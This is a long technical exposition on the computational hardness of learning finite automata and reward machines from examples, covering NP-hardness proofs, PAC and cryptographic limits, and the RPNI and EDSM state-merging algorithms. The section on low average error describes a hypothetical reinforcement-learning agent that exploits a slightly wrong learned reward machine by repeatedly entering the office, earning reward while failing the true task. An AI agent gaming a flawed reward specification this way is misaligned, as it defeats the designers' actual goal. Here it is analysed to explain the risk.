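The initial state must accept, because ε is in the first row. The states after v₁, v₂ and v₃ must reject, so none of them is the initial state. They also differ from one another, because e₁₂ leads to acceptance after v₁ and to rejection after v₂, and e₁₃ and e₂₃ separate the other two pairs in the same way. The automaton therefore needs at least four states. Four are enough if each vertex event leads from the initial state to a separate state, and each edge event leads from the state for its lower-numbered vertex back to the initial state and leaves the state for its higher-numbered vertex unchanged.

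If the edge between v₂ and v₃ is missing, the sample no longer contains the words v₂e₂₃ and v₃e₂₃. Nothing in the sample then distinguishes v₂ from v₃, so they can lead to the same state, and three states are enough. In general, a graph has a K-colouring exactly when a DFA with K + 1 states fits its sample. The colours are the rejecting states that the automaton reaches after the vertex events.

The triangle is an easy case because every choice is forced. In a graph with four vertices in a row, joined by edges v₁v₂, v₂v₃ and v₃v₄, two colours suffice if they alternate, so the smallest automaton has three states. But no edge joins v₁ to v₄, and a state-merging program might well merge those two first. The merged state then conflicts with v₂ (because of v₁) and with v₃ (because of v₄), and v₂ and v₃ conflict with each other, so the program ends up with four states. The first merge was consistent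 with the sample but ruled out the smallest automaton. In a large graph, a program must make many such choices, and the consequences of each may appear only much later.

### Rewards at every step do not make it easy

The problem remains computationally hard even when every prefix is labelled. Zhang's sample is already prefix-closed, since it labels ε, every vertex event and the two-event words that extend them.

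We can rewrite the triangle as six episodes of two steps each. The first step always earns 0. The second earns 1 in the episodes v₁e₁₂, v₁e₁₃ and v₂e₂₃, and 0 in the other three. No episode begins with an edge event or has a vertex event second, so the initial state can also serve as the state for one of the vertices. The smallest reward machine therefore has three states, one fewer than the DFA. The same argument works for every graph, with K states for K colours. Each episode contains at most one reward, on its last step, as in the coffee task, so finding the smallest machine is hard even for tasks that give one reward and then end.

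This version needs a separate event for each vertex and edge of the graph. Dumitru and colleagues need only two events, 0 and 1. They number the vertices and edges in binary, and write each word as a vertex's number, then L zeros, then an edge's number. Among the prefixes that end within the block of zeros, only the one that ends at the last zero is a positive example. The automaton has to count the zeros to fit these labels, which takes a chain of L + 1 different states. Two vertices can share a chain only if no edge joins them. With L large enough for the chains to outweigh all the other states, the graph has a K-colouring exactly when a DFA with fewer than (K + 1)L states fits. For the triangle, L = 25 is enough. Its sample consists of six words of 29 events and all their prefixes, and the smallest consistent DFA has at least 75 and fewer than 100 states.

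Finding the smallest automaton can be hard even when the sample is one uninterrupted run. In a second construction, Dumitru and colleagues join all the words end to end and put N more zeros in front of each, with N larger than (K + 1)L. In each block of added zeros, the verdict is "accept" until the last zero, where it is "reject". An automaton within the size limit is too small to contain two such chains, so it must return to the same state after every block, as though a new episode had begun. With L = 25 and N = 101, the triangle becomes a single string of 780 events.

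Their proofs also cover Moore and Mealy machines with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose an agent logs one long run, recording one of two events and a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest reward machine for every such log.

### Settling for a small automaton instead of the smallest

An automaton somewhat larger than the smallest might be good enough. Li and Vazirani showed in 1987 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one within a factor of 9/8 of the smallest size. Their result did not rule out guarantees with larger factors, such as two or ten.

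Pitt and Warmuth proved that, if P ≠ NP, then for every constant k no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states, where opt is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA. Even k = 3, which would allow almost a million states where a hundred suffice, is too strict a guarantee for any polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem holds even with only two events. It also holds if the algorithm may return a regular expression or a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for the same event. If the number of events can grow with the problem, the exponent can grow too, and for every ε > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee fewer than opt^((1 − ε) log log opt) states.

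For k = 2, Pitt and Warmuth start from a hard satisfiability problem in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. For any odd number p, they translate a formula into a sample whose smallest consistent automaton has p states if the formula has a solution and at least p² states if it doesn't. The p-state automaton is a counter that moves one step around a cycle whenever it reads the event of a true variable. An algorithm that always returned a consistent automaton with fewer than opt² states, where opt is the size of the smallest one, could therefore be used to decide whether the formula has a solution. A more elaborate construction raises the lower bound from p² to pᵏ.

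One can also measure the excess against the sample's size n, the total number of bits in all its words. Pitt and Warmuth had ruled out a factor of about n^(1/14). Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, raised this to n^(1−ε) for every constant ε > 0. Specifically, they proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish samples with a consistent DFA of n^ε states from samples where every consistent DFA has at least n^(1−ε) states. If n is 10¹² and ε is 1/4, those sizes are a thousand and a billion states.

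This bound is nearly tight. The prefix tree acceptor can be built quickly and has at most about n states, so it is larger than the smallest automaton by at most a factor of order n. In the worst case, then, no fast algorithm can guarantee an automaton much smaller than the prefix tree acceptor, which merely stores the sample.

Chalermsook and colleagues also begin with colouring, where it is NP-hard to tell graphs that need very few colours from graphs that need almost as many colours as they have vertices. In their samples, as in Zhang's, the states the automaton reaches after reading the vertex names form a colouring. The automaton also needs states to read the names, and for a single graph these can obscure the difference in the number of colours. To prevent this, they multiply the graph by itself, replacing each vertex with a copy of the graph, and repeat this many times. Each repetition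 roughly multiplies the number of colours and shrinks the share of states used to read the names, until the number of colours determines the size of the automaton.

Neither of these proofs uses samples in which every prefix is labeled. Dumitru and colleagues extend hardness of approximation to prefix-closed samples over two events, and to Moore and Mealy machines. They state the result for every polynomial ratio, but the samples in their proof do not support this. An automaton with a separate chain for each vertex always fits, and it has fewer than (V + 1)L states, where V is the number of vertices. The smallest automaton has opt states, where opt is at least L and L is more than 4V, so the automaton with separate chains has fewer than opt² states. The construction can still rule out guarantees within any constant factor and within small powers such as opt^1.4.

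It is not known how closely the size of the smallest automaton can be approximated from a single run. The blocks of N zeros that act as resets force every consistent automaton to have at least N states, and an automaton with one chain per vertex has fewer than 2N. The construction therefore cannot rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor of two. Dumitru and colleagues leave open whether a different construction would give a stronger result or whether a good approximation algorithm exists. They point out that the prefixes of one string form a path, while those of several strings form a tree, so the task is to group the positions along the run, which may be easier to approximate.

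### Samples without gaps

The problem is tractable when the sample labels every word up to some length. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin gave a polynomial-time algorithm for this case in 1973. It works through the histories from short to long and keeps a list of those that represent distinct states, starting with ε. It compares each new history with those on the list, using every continuation that the sample labels for both. If the new history differs from all of them, the algorithm adds it to the list. Otherwise, it merges the new history with one that it agrees with and does not explore its continuations.

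The histories on the list all differ from one another, so no consistent automaton can have fewer states than the list has histories. The merges are safe because the shorter history already has a label for every continuation that the longer one has, so the longer one adds no evidence that could cause a conflict later. Such a conflict arose with the four vertices in a row, where v₁ and v₄ each had evidence that the other lacked.

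Suppose the sample for the coffee task labels all seven words of up to two events. The algorithm puts ε, c and co on its list and merges o with ε. The sample shows only that cc fails, as ε and c do, so cc could be merged with either. If the algorithm picks ε, the earlier of the two, it quickly finds a smallest consistent automaton for the wrong task, in which a second coffee cancels the first. If the sample labels all fifteen words of up to three events, the success of cco separates cc from ε, and the algorithm returns the automaton for the coffee task.

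An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of its sample may still need an enormous sample if every word up to a given length must be labelled. With two possible events, labelling every word of up to 20 events takes more than two million labels. Pitt and Warmuth cite Angluin's proof that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of the words up to the given length is missing.

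The difficulty depends on which words are missing from the sample. Dumitru and colleagues describe two weaker conditions. Vázquez de Parga and colleagues showed in 2016 that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm still returns a smallest DFA if the sample is "reasonably complete". Zhang's condition, semantic completeness, is weaker again. Roughly, it requires that when a history with the most evidence in the sample is compared with any other history, either some labelled continuation separates the two or the evidence about one includes the evidence about the other. Zhang proved that a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest DFA for every sample that is both prefix-closed and semantically complete. His colouring reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard for prefix-closed samples without semantic completeness. In the triangle, an edge event separates every pair of vertices, but in the row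 of four, no continuation separates v₁ from v₄ and the evidence about neither includes the evidence about the other.

An agent that receives a reward at every step automatically collects prefix-closed data. To meet the other conditions, it has to try the same continuations after different histories.

### Hard in the worst case

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm works for every sample, but it does not imply that most samples are hard. When the numbers of states and events are fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of candidate automata is also fixed and the time to test them grows only in proportion to the size of the sample. A three-state automaton for a coffee task is therefore easy to find, however many episodes the agent has recorded.

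In an early experiment, described in *Limits of Exact Algorithms For Inference of Minimum Size Finite State Machines*, Oliveira and Edwards tested four programs on samples from three machines of at most eight states. Each sample was one random string of 10 to 65 events, with the machine's output recorded at every step. Two of the programs were general tools for simplifying incompletely specified machines, and their running time grew exponentially with the length of the string. The other two searched directly for a small consistent machine. Their running time grew much more slowly with the length of the string, but exponentially with the number of states in the final machine.

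In a second test, Oliveira and Edwards ran the two direct searches on 575 samples from 115 random machines, using 1990s workstations. Each sample had twenty strings of 30 events, and each program had one hour per sample. The two programs performed very similarly, although they searched in quite different ways. Oliveira and Edwards left open whether such problems become intrinsically very difficult at around 13 to 15 states or whether better algorithms would handle more states. Researchers have since built several exact tools on Boolean satisfiability solvers (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024).

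The theorems also assume that the learner is limited to a fixed sample, so they do not apply to L\*, which can query its teacher for missing labels.

A learner may not need the smallest automaton. *Efficient Algorithms for the Inference of Minimum Size DFAs* notes that a larger one may still classify unseen strings accurately, and that state-merging heuristics, which can run in polynomial time, have had considerable success in finding small ones. The bounds on approximation limit how small an automaton a polynomial-time heuristic can guarantee. They do not by themselves settle whether a learner could predict well with a large automaton or another kind of model.

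## Is it easier to ask only for good predictions?

To predict well, a learner only has to correctly classify most of the traces it will encounter. It does not need to find the smallest automaton, or even the correct one. Leslie Valiant proposed a precise version of this goal in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

Warmuth's *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning* defines PAC learning for DFAs. An unknown DFA of size at most s labels traces of at most n events, which are drawn independently from a probability distribution P that the learner does not know. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new trace from P. For any tolerances ε and δ, the learner must return a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner is efficient if the number of traces it uses and its running time are polynomial in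 s, n, 1/ε and 1/δ. These requirements must hold for every target DFA and every distribution P.

One of the six candidate machines rewards an office visit at any event except the first. It differs from the coffee task only on traces that begin with oo. If one trace in a thousand begins that way, the machine's error is at most 0.001, so it is an acceptable answer for ε = 0.01, although it would count as a failure under identification in the limit.

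In proper learning, the hypothesis must itself be a DFA. In improper learning, it can be any program that computes a verdict in polynomial time, such as a neural network. The extra freedom can make a hard problem easy. Consider formulas with two terms joined by "or", where each term joins variables by "and". Learning them properly is NP-hard. But (x and y) or (r and s) is equivalent to

(x or r) and (x or s) and (y or r) and (y or s),

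so a learner can look for a formula of the second kind instead. It starts with every possible two-variable clause and deletes those that some positive example violates, which is fast.

An improper predictor classifies traces but may not have a small set of states. This is a drawback for a reinforcement-learning agent, because the Q-learning update for reward machines uses the machine state u to make the reward Markovian.

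### When the answer must be a DFA

Warmuth describes how a proper PAC learner could be used to find automata that fit a fixed sample. Let P give equal probability to each of the q different traces in the sample, and set ε below 1/q. Even one wrong verdict would give an error of at least 1/q, so a hypothesis with error at most ε must fit the whole sample.

If the learner always returned a DFA no larger than the target, it would therefore solve the smallest-automaton problem with high probability. That would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm always answers no when the correct answer is no, and answers yes at least half the time when it is yes. Most complexity theorists believe NP and RP differ.

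However, PAC learning allows the DFA to be larger than the target and to grow with 1/ε. With ε below 1/q, it could be as large as the prefix tree acceptor. The bound that Pitt and Warmuth proved on approximating the smallest automaton was too weak to exclude this. Chalermsook and colleagues settled the question 25 years later by combining their stronger bound with a theorem that Board and Pitt had published in 1992. The idea is to accept some errors and then repair them:

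1. Run the learner on the sample with a moderate ε. The DFA it returns is much smaller than the sample but may give the wrong verdict on up to εq traces.
2. Build the prefix tree of those traces and place it in front of the DFA. As long as a trace stays within the tree, the new automaton gives the DFA's verdict, except that it reverses the verdict on the traces that the DFA got wrong. When a trace leaves the tree, it continues from the state it would have reached in the DFA.
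3. The repaired automaton fits the whole sample. The repair adds about as many states as the wrongly judged traces have events, so with a suitable ε the total stays well below the size of the sample.

This procedure would distinguish samples that a very small DFA fits from samples that need a DFA almost as large as the sample, and making that distinction is NP-hard. So unless NP = RP, no efficient PAC learner for DFAs can output DFAs as its hypotheses.

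### A secret that examples do not reveal

This argument fails for improper learning, because a lookup table is a valid program and always fits the sample. Chalermsook and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that many standard ways of reducing NP-hard problems to improper learning cannot work unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. Hardness proofs for improper learning therefore start from stronger assumptions.

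Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* starts from public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her and keeps the key for decrypting them. Eve, an eavesdropper, can use the published method to make as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she wants. These pairs are labelled examples of decryption. Decryption is a simple function for anyone with the key, but if a program could learn it from these examples, Eve could read Alice's mail without the key.

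With the RSA cryptosystem, the construction goes as follows:

1. Alice chooses two large primes, publishes their product N and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d. The ciphertext of a message x is y = xᵉ mod N (the remainder after division by N). Alice recovers x as yᵈ mod N.
2. The learner has to predict only the last binary digit of x. Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that guessing this digit noticeably better than a coin toss is as hard as recovering all of x.
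3. Each example contains N, e and the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. Eve can compute this list from y, so it reveals nothing new.
4. Someone who knows d multiplies the powers in the list that the binary form of d selects, takes the remainder and reads off the last digit. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this, because the powers are already there and only one long multiplication remains.

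In a small example, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 5 is encrypted as 26, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 33. The list is 26, 16, 25, where each number after the first is the square of the previous one, modulo 33. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice multiplies all three numbers to get 10,400, which leaves the remainder 5, the original message. The last binary digit of 5 is 1, so this is a positive example.

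The examples contain enough information to determine the answer, but computing it is hard. N and e together determine d, so a learner with unlimited time could factor N after seeing one example.

### Letting the automaton read its input again

A formula can use its variables in any order, but a DFA reads its input once from left to right. Suppose an input has 100 binary digits, and a formula is true if the first and 51st digits are both 1, or the second and 52nd are, and so on up to the 50th and 100th. After reading the first 50 digits, a DFA must be in a different state for each possible combination of them, so it needs at least 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵.

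Pitt and Warmuth got around this by repeating the input, which Warmuth explains for formulas of this kind. If each example consists of 50 copies of the same 100 digits, the DFA can check one pair of digits per copy. It needs at most about 10,000 states, enough to record its position and whether the first digit of the current pair was 1.

The same trick works for any formula. The DFA tests one occurrence of a variable in each copy. It skips the second part of an "or" if the first part is true, and the second part of an "and" if the first part is false. The number of states is roughly the number of variable occurrences times the length of the input.

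Warmuth calls this a prediction-preserving reduction. A fast program rewrites each example, here by copying it, and a separate rule maps each target formula to a DFA that classifies the rewritten examples as the formula classifies the originals. The DFA must be at most polynomially larger than the formula, but nobody has to construct it, because the learner receives only examples.

Eve can now use a DFA learner to attack RSA. She encrypts random messages, lists the powers, copies each example the required number of times, and gives the labeled results to the learner. When she intercepts a ciphertext, she prepares it in the same way and asks for a prediction. An efficient PAC learner for DFAs would therefore break RSA, whatever form its hypotheses take.

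Kearns and Valiant prove the same result by assuming the hardness of either recognising which numbers are squares mod N or factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave the remainder 3 when divided by 4. Their theorem holds even if every string that the DFA accepts has the same length, and even if the learner only needs to be weak, meaning that its accuracy must exceed one half by just 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. Weak learning is no easier than PAC learning, because Robert Schapire proved that any class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient PAC learner.

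The automata in the proof are very different from the one for the coffee task. With primes of 1,024 bits each, a single example may take 4.2 million bits before any copying. The theorem shows that no efficient method works for all DFAs if RSA is secure, but it gives no reason to think that a task with three or ten states is hard. It also doesn't apply to quantum computers, which could factor N in polynomial time with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

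### Hardness without number theory

Later results rest on different assumptions. In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) assume that no efficient algorithm can prove that certain random constraint problems have no solution, an assumption they call fairly strong. They use it to show that formulas made of "and" terms joined by "or" are hard to learn even improperly. Copying the input extends the result to DFAs.

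*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves that even weak learning of DFAs is hard when all binary strings of a given length are equally likely. Leonard Pitt had asked in 1989 whether DFAs are learnable in this setting. The result does not rely on a distribution that could seem artificial, like the one in the RSA proof, where only strings that encode a ciphertext occur. It does assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. A local pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a random string, and each output digit depends on only a few input digits.

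### Conditions that make learning feasible

Membership queries remove the difficulty for DFAs. Angluin's L\* also uses equivalence queries, but Kearns and Valiant note that random examples can replace them. The learner tests each hypothesis on fresh random traces. A wrong verdict serves as a counterexample, and a hypothesis that passes enough tests probably has an error below ε. For Eve, a membership query would mean asking Alice to reveal the last digit of a message Eve chooses, which the theorem does not allow. An agent in an environment can make membership queries only about traces it can produce.

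Membership queries do not help with every class of tasks. Angluin and Kharitonov show in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under the same cryptographic assumptions, these queries are not enough for predicting intersections of DFAs. A task with many separate requirements, each with its own small automaton, is such an intersection. Combining ten requirements with ten states each into a single DFA may require 10¹⁰ states, and the running time of L\* grows with that number.

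Random automata are another exception. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) describes a 1997 result by Freund and colleagues on "typical" automata, in which an adversary may choose the transitions but a coin toss decides whether each state accepts or rejects. They showed that a learner can learn such automata efficiently from random walks, where every event is equally likely at each step. Random verdicts help because two different states usually give different verdicts after some short continuation, which a random walk soon follows. Many task automata are not typical in this sense. A task that gives a single reward, at the end, has one accepting state however many steps lead up to it. Coin tosses would almost never produce a 100-state machine with only one accepting state.

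If the number of states and events is small and fixed, the learner can try every automaton, as it can when looking for the smallest one. An automaton with a large error is unlikely to fit a large random sample. The cryptographic theorem doesn't apply here because its automata grow with the length of the key.

The distribution of the traces can also make learning easier, although the result for equally likely strings shows that a simple distribution is not enough. The clearest positive results concern a related problem, learning how likely each trace is. In a probabilistic DFA, every state assigns a probability to each next event and to stopping. Balle, Castro and Gavaldà report in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata* that learning these automata is in general as hard as learning parity from noisy labels. Parity here means whether a hidden selection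 of the input digits contains an odd number of ones, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning it from noisy labels.

The problem becomes tractable if any two states differ clearly in what tends to follow them. Let μ be a number such that, for every pair of states, some continuation is at least μ more likely from one than from the other. Some algorithms run in time polynomial in 1/μ, the number of states and a few other quantities. In the coffee task with rewards included in the traces, an agent that wanders at random quickly reveals whether it has coffee, because its next office visit earns a reward only if it does. For parity over 20 digits, an automaton with 42 states is enough, but for some pairs of its states, no continuation's probability differs by more than about two in a million.

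Balle and colleagues prove that algorithms that compare states in the usual way cannot avoid this dependence on μ. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2026) gives a PAC guarantee for a state-merging program of this general kind, which processes traces as they arrive and can undo earlier merges.

### Low average error and an agent that optimises

Kearns and Valiant point out that PAC learning measures error on the same distribution that supplied the examples. A hypothesis can be wrong on very rare examples, since they add almost nothing to its error. This is reasonable for a program that only classifies more traces of the same kind. A task automaton is used differently, because an agent searches for the behavior that the automaton rewards most.

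Suppose the learner returns the machine that rewards an office visit at any event except the first, with an error of at most 0.001. The office is close to the agent's starting point and the coffee square is far away, so the quickest way to earn the reward is to enter the office, leave and enter again. An agent trained on this machine will therefore produce oo in every episode. The machine rewards all of these episodes, but they all fail the true task. Its error on these episodes is 1, rather than at most 0.001, although neither the machine nor the task has changed.

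More generally, if the agent's new behavior makes no trace more than C times as likely as it was under P, an error of ε can grow to at most Cε. In the example, C is 1,000, so the learner would have to reach ε = 0.00001 before the change to keep the error below 1 per cent after it. The number of traces it needs grows with 1/ε. If the agent moves to a trace that had probability zero under P, no such C exists, and even a hypothesis with no error on P may be wrong about that trace.

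## Which traces let a fast algorithm recover the exact automaton?

The hardness proofs use the worst possible sample or distribution for the learner. A teacher who knows the task can instead pick traces from which a polynomial-time algorithm recovers the exact automaton. Labeling every word up to a sufficient length works, but the size of that sample grows exponentially with the length. For a DFA with n states, the teacher can select a smaller set that is also enough, with a number of traces polynomial in n.

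### Characteristic samples

A characteristic sample is relative to a target language and a particular algorithm. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (Habermehl and Loulergue, 2026) requires that the algorithm return an automaton for the target when given the sample, and that it still do so when given the sample plus any further correctly labelled traces. The second condition excludes samples that work only by luck. It also means the useful traces can be anywhere in the data, without anyone having to pick them out.

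Gold (1978) proved that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard, but also that a polynomial-time algorithm can identify DFAs in the limit. De la Higuera's *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* (1997) studied a stricter requirement, identification in the limit from polynomial time and data. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in the total length of the traces in its sample, and every target must have a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in the size of the target's automaton or grammar. De la Higuera showed that this requirement corresponds to Goldman and Mathias's teaching model, in which a teacher chooses examples and an adversary may add more correct ones before the learner sees them.

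### How RPNI works

José Oncina and Pedro García published the standard algorithm, RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), in 1992. It is a form of state merging with a fixed order. Red states are those that the algorithm has decided to keep, and blue states are the candidates for merging:

1. Build the prefix tree of the sample, mark its states as accepting, rejecting or unmarked, and colour the root red.
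2. Colour blue every state that is one event away from a red state and is not red itself.
3. Take the first blue state, ordering states by the shortest trace that reaches them. Shorter traces come first, and traces of equal length go in alphabetical order.
4. Try to merge it with each red state in turn, in the same order. If the two states both have a successor on the same event, merge those successors too, and continue until every state again has at most one successor per event. This step is called folding.
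5. If folding joins an accepting state with a rejecting one, undo the whole merge and try the next red state. Otherwise keep the merge.
6. If no red state fits, colour the blue state red. Return to step 2 until no blue states remain.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), which uses RPNI in reinforcement learning, notes that the algorithm needs to work from the root towards the leaves to converge. Some versions, such as the one in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025), build the tree from the successes alone and check each merge against the failures.

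The first coffee sample has the success co and the failures ε, c and o. The tree has four states, and RPNI runs as follows:

- It tries to merge c with ε. Folding joins co, a success, with o, a failure, so the merge fails and c becomes red.
- It tries to merge o with ε. Both are failures and o has no successors, so the merge stands, and event o now leads from ε back to ε.
- It tries to merge co with ε and then with c. Both are failures, so co becomes red.

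The result has the right three states but no transition for a second c, because no trace in the sample contains cc. If we treat the missing transition as leading to a rejecting dead end, the automaton wrongly rejects cco. The sample allows a merge with either ε or c, and the transition for o from the initial state is correct only because RPNI tried ε first.

### Building a sample that works

A teacher who has the target DFA can supply the missing evidence. For every state q, let τ(q) be its access word, the first trace in RPNI's order that reaches q. For every two states p and q, let the ending d(p, q) be a continuation that distinguishes them. Habermehl and Loulergue give a recipe for a more general kind of automaton. For a DFA, it produces two groups of traces, each with its correct label:

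- For every state p and every other state q, the trace τ(p) followed by d(p, q).
- For every transition from p to r on an event a, and every state q other than r, the trace τ(p), then a, then d(r, q).

When RPNI reaches the blue state for that transition, these traces make every merge with a wrong red state fail. If r is already red, only the merge with r can succeed; otherwise all merges fail, and the blue state correctly becomes a new red state. Extra traces cannot block a correct merge, because two histories that reach the same state of the target automaton never have conflicting labels.

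With n states and k events, the recipe gives at most kn(n − 1) + n² traces. An access word needs at most n − 1 events and a distinguishing ending at most n − 2, so no trace is longer than 2n − 2 events. For ten states and two events, the recipe gives at most 280 traces chosen for one target, whereas the set that identifies any ten-state target has 524,287.

For the coffee task, let success be permanent, so that traces may continue after it and both transitions out of state 2 lead back to state 2. The access words are ε, c and co. The ending o distinguishes state 0 from state 1, and the empty ending distinguishes both from state 2. After removing duplicates, the recipe gives nine traces: the successes co, cco, coc and coo, and the failures ε, c, o, cc and oo.

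### The coffee task, merge by merge

Adding one more success, oco, gives a sample of ten traces. Their prefix tree has eleven states. The extra one is oc, which is a prefix of oco but has no label of its own. RPNI starts with ε as the only red state and tests these merges:

| Blue state | Red state | What the merge joins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | ε | co (success) with o (failure) | fails, so c becomes red |
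| o | ε | also oo with ε, oc with c, and oco with co | stands: o leads from 0 to 0 |
| cc | ε | cco (success) with ε (failure) | fails |
| cc | c | also cco with co | stands: c leads from 1 to 1 |
| co | ε | a success with a failure | fails |
| co | c | a success with a failure | fails, so co becomes red |
| coc | ε, then c | a success with a failure | both fail |
| coc | co | two successes | stands: c leads from 2 to 2 |
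| coo | ε, then c | a success with a failure | both fail |
| coo | co | two successes | stands: o leads from 2 to 2 |

RPNI tests twelve merges, rejects eight and keeps four, which produces the true three-state machine with every transition defined. The trace cco matters most for the second coffee. When RPNI tries to merge cc with ε, event o already leads from ε back to ε, so the success of cco would make the initial state accepting.

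RPNI needs even fewer traces here, returning the same machine from the six traces c, o, co, cco, coc and coo. From these traces, a version that tried the most recent red state first would merge o with c and learn the wrong task. Adding the failed trace oo would prevent this, because the merge would join oo with co, which succeeds. The six traces are therefore a characteristic sample for RPNI, but not for this variant.

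If an agent observes the verdict after every step and knows that the empty trace fails, it can collect the nine traces in four episodes: oo, cco, coc and coo.

### Why the problem is still NP-hard

RPNI runs in polynomial time on every sample and always returns a consistent DFA. That DFA need not be the smallest, as *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) points out. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* states that RPNI returns the smallest DFA for the target if the sample contains enough of the right traces, and that such a sample of polynomial size always exists. The samples in the NP-hardness proofs lack some of these traces.

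In the four-vertex path v₁ to v₄, merging v₁ with v₄ too early leads to four states where three are enough. RPNI makes this mistake if the events are ordered v₁, v₄, v₂, v₃.

One more labelled trace would prevent this. In the three-state DFA, v₄ and v₂ lead to the same state, so v₄e₁₂ fails, while v₁e₁₂ succeeds. If the sample includes v₄e₁₂ as a failure, RPNI keeps v₁ and v₄ apart and finds the three-state DFA. But choosing that label requires already knowing that v₁ and v₄ should have different colours. For a large graph, choosing such labels correctly is as hard as finding the colouring, so a characteristic sample provides the part of the solution that is hard to compute.

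### Merging where there is most evidence

RPNI accepts the first merge that does not fail, even if almost nothing in the sample supports it. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Kevin Lang and colleagues introduced in 1998, compares the possible merges before choosing one. In each round of the pseudocode in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, the algorithm first looks for a blue state that cannot merge with any red state and, if it finds one, turns it red. Otherwise it scores every red-blue pair and performs the merge with the highest score.

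*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) scores a merge by the number of compatibility checks it triggers, computed as the number of states it removes. A merge that forces many other states together could have failed at any of those checks, so its success is better evidence that it is right. On the ten coffee traces, EDSM first makes c and co red. Merging o with ε then removes four states, merging cc with c removes two, and merging either coc or coo with co removes one. EDSM performs the merges in that order and also returns the true machine.

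On the first coffee sample, merging o with ε and merging o with c score the same because each removes one state, so the order of the states still breaks the tie. The same happens with the four vertices in a row, where every possible merge removes one state.

Neither algorithm separates states that it has merged. A wrong merge changes every later test, because folding then combines evidence from histories that belong to different states of the target. Correct merges may then fail, as they do for v₂ and v₃ in the row of four. The algorithm then adds states, which keeps the automaton consistent and hides the original mistake. The program by Baumgartner and Verwer can undo merges, but deciding which merge was wrong takes extra work.

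The merge order also affects the guarantee. RPNI's order does not depend on the data, so a teacher can predict which merges it will test. With EDSM, extra correct traces can change the scores and therefore the order. Habermehl and Loulergue note that evidence-driven algorithms do not always have characteristic samples, although in practice they quickly converge on small consistent automata. *Polynomial characteristic sets for DFA identification* (2012) studies the effect of merge order and proves a sufficient condition for a polynomial-size characteristic sample to exist.

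### Where small samples cannot exist

De la Higuera proved that several other ways of describing languages, including nondeterministic finite automata, context-free grammars and linear grammars, do not allow identification from polynomial time and data. Nondeterministic automata do not allow it because two small ones can agree on all shorter traces and differ only on very long ones.

Suppose an automaton reads a single event, repeated any number of times. The first event can move it into any one of six cycles, with lengths 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and it accepts a trace if at least one choice of cycle leads to an accepting state. The initial state accepts, and each cycle accepts unless the number of events so far is a multiple of its length. The automaton has 42 states and rejects only traces whose length is a positive multiple of all six cycle lengths. The shortest such trace has 30,030 events,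 and on all shorter traces the automaton gives the same results as a one-state automaton that accepts everything.

Suppose an algorithm had a characteristic sample for each of these two languages, and every trace in both samples had fewer than 30,030 events. All the labels would then be correct for both languages, so given the two samples together, the algorithm would have to return both languages, which is impossible. At least one sample must therefore contain a trace of 30,030 events or more. With more primes, this length grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. This problem does not arise for DFAs because they are larger. The smallest DFA for the first language has 30,031 states, so a trace of 30,030 events is not long relative to its size.

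The common types of nondeterministic automata for infinite words also lack characteristic samples of polynomial size, as Angluin and Fisman (2024) report in *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages*.

### Reward machines, number ranges and clocks

RPNI also works for machines that output rewards. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) adapts it to environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Two states may merge if they give the same reward for every observation-action pair recorded in both, and folding extends this test to their successors. Wu and colleagues also infer a second automaton, called a transition machine, which predicts the agent's next observation. Its states record, for example, whether the agent has the key to a locked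 room.

They prove that their algorithm finds the smallest correct machine if the sample visits every state, uses every transition, and contains conflicting evidence for any two recorded histories that lead to different states. The last condition is stronger than RPNI needs. In the ten coffee traces, cc and oo lead to different states, but no recorded continuation separates them because ooo is missing. RPNI still succeeds because it never has to distinguish those two histories directly.

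Wu and colleagues tested their method on a 25 by 25 grid. From 1,000 traces, the full method found a reward machine with two states and a transition machine with seven. When they stopped adding the transition machine's state to each observation, the same traces gave a reward machine with 218 states, and 10,000 traces gave one with 15. Some of the extra states come from hidden changes in the environment that the reward machine now has to track, but the drop from 218 to 15 shows that too little data can also greatly enlarge the machine.

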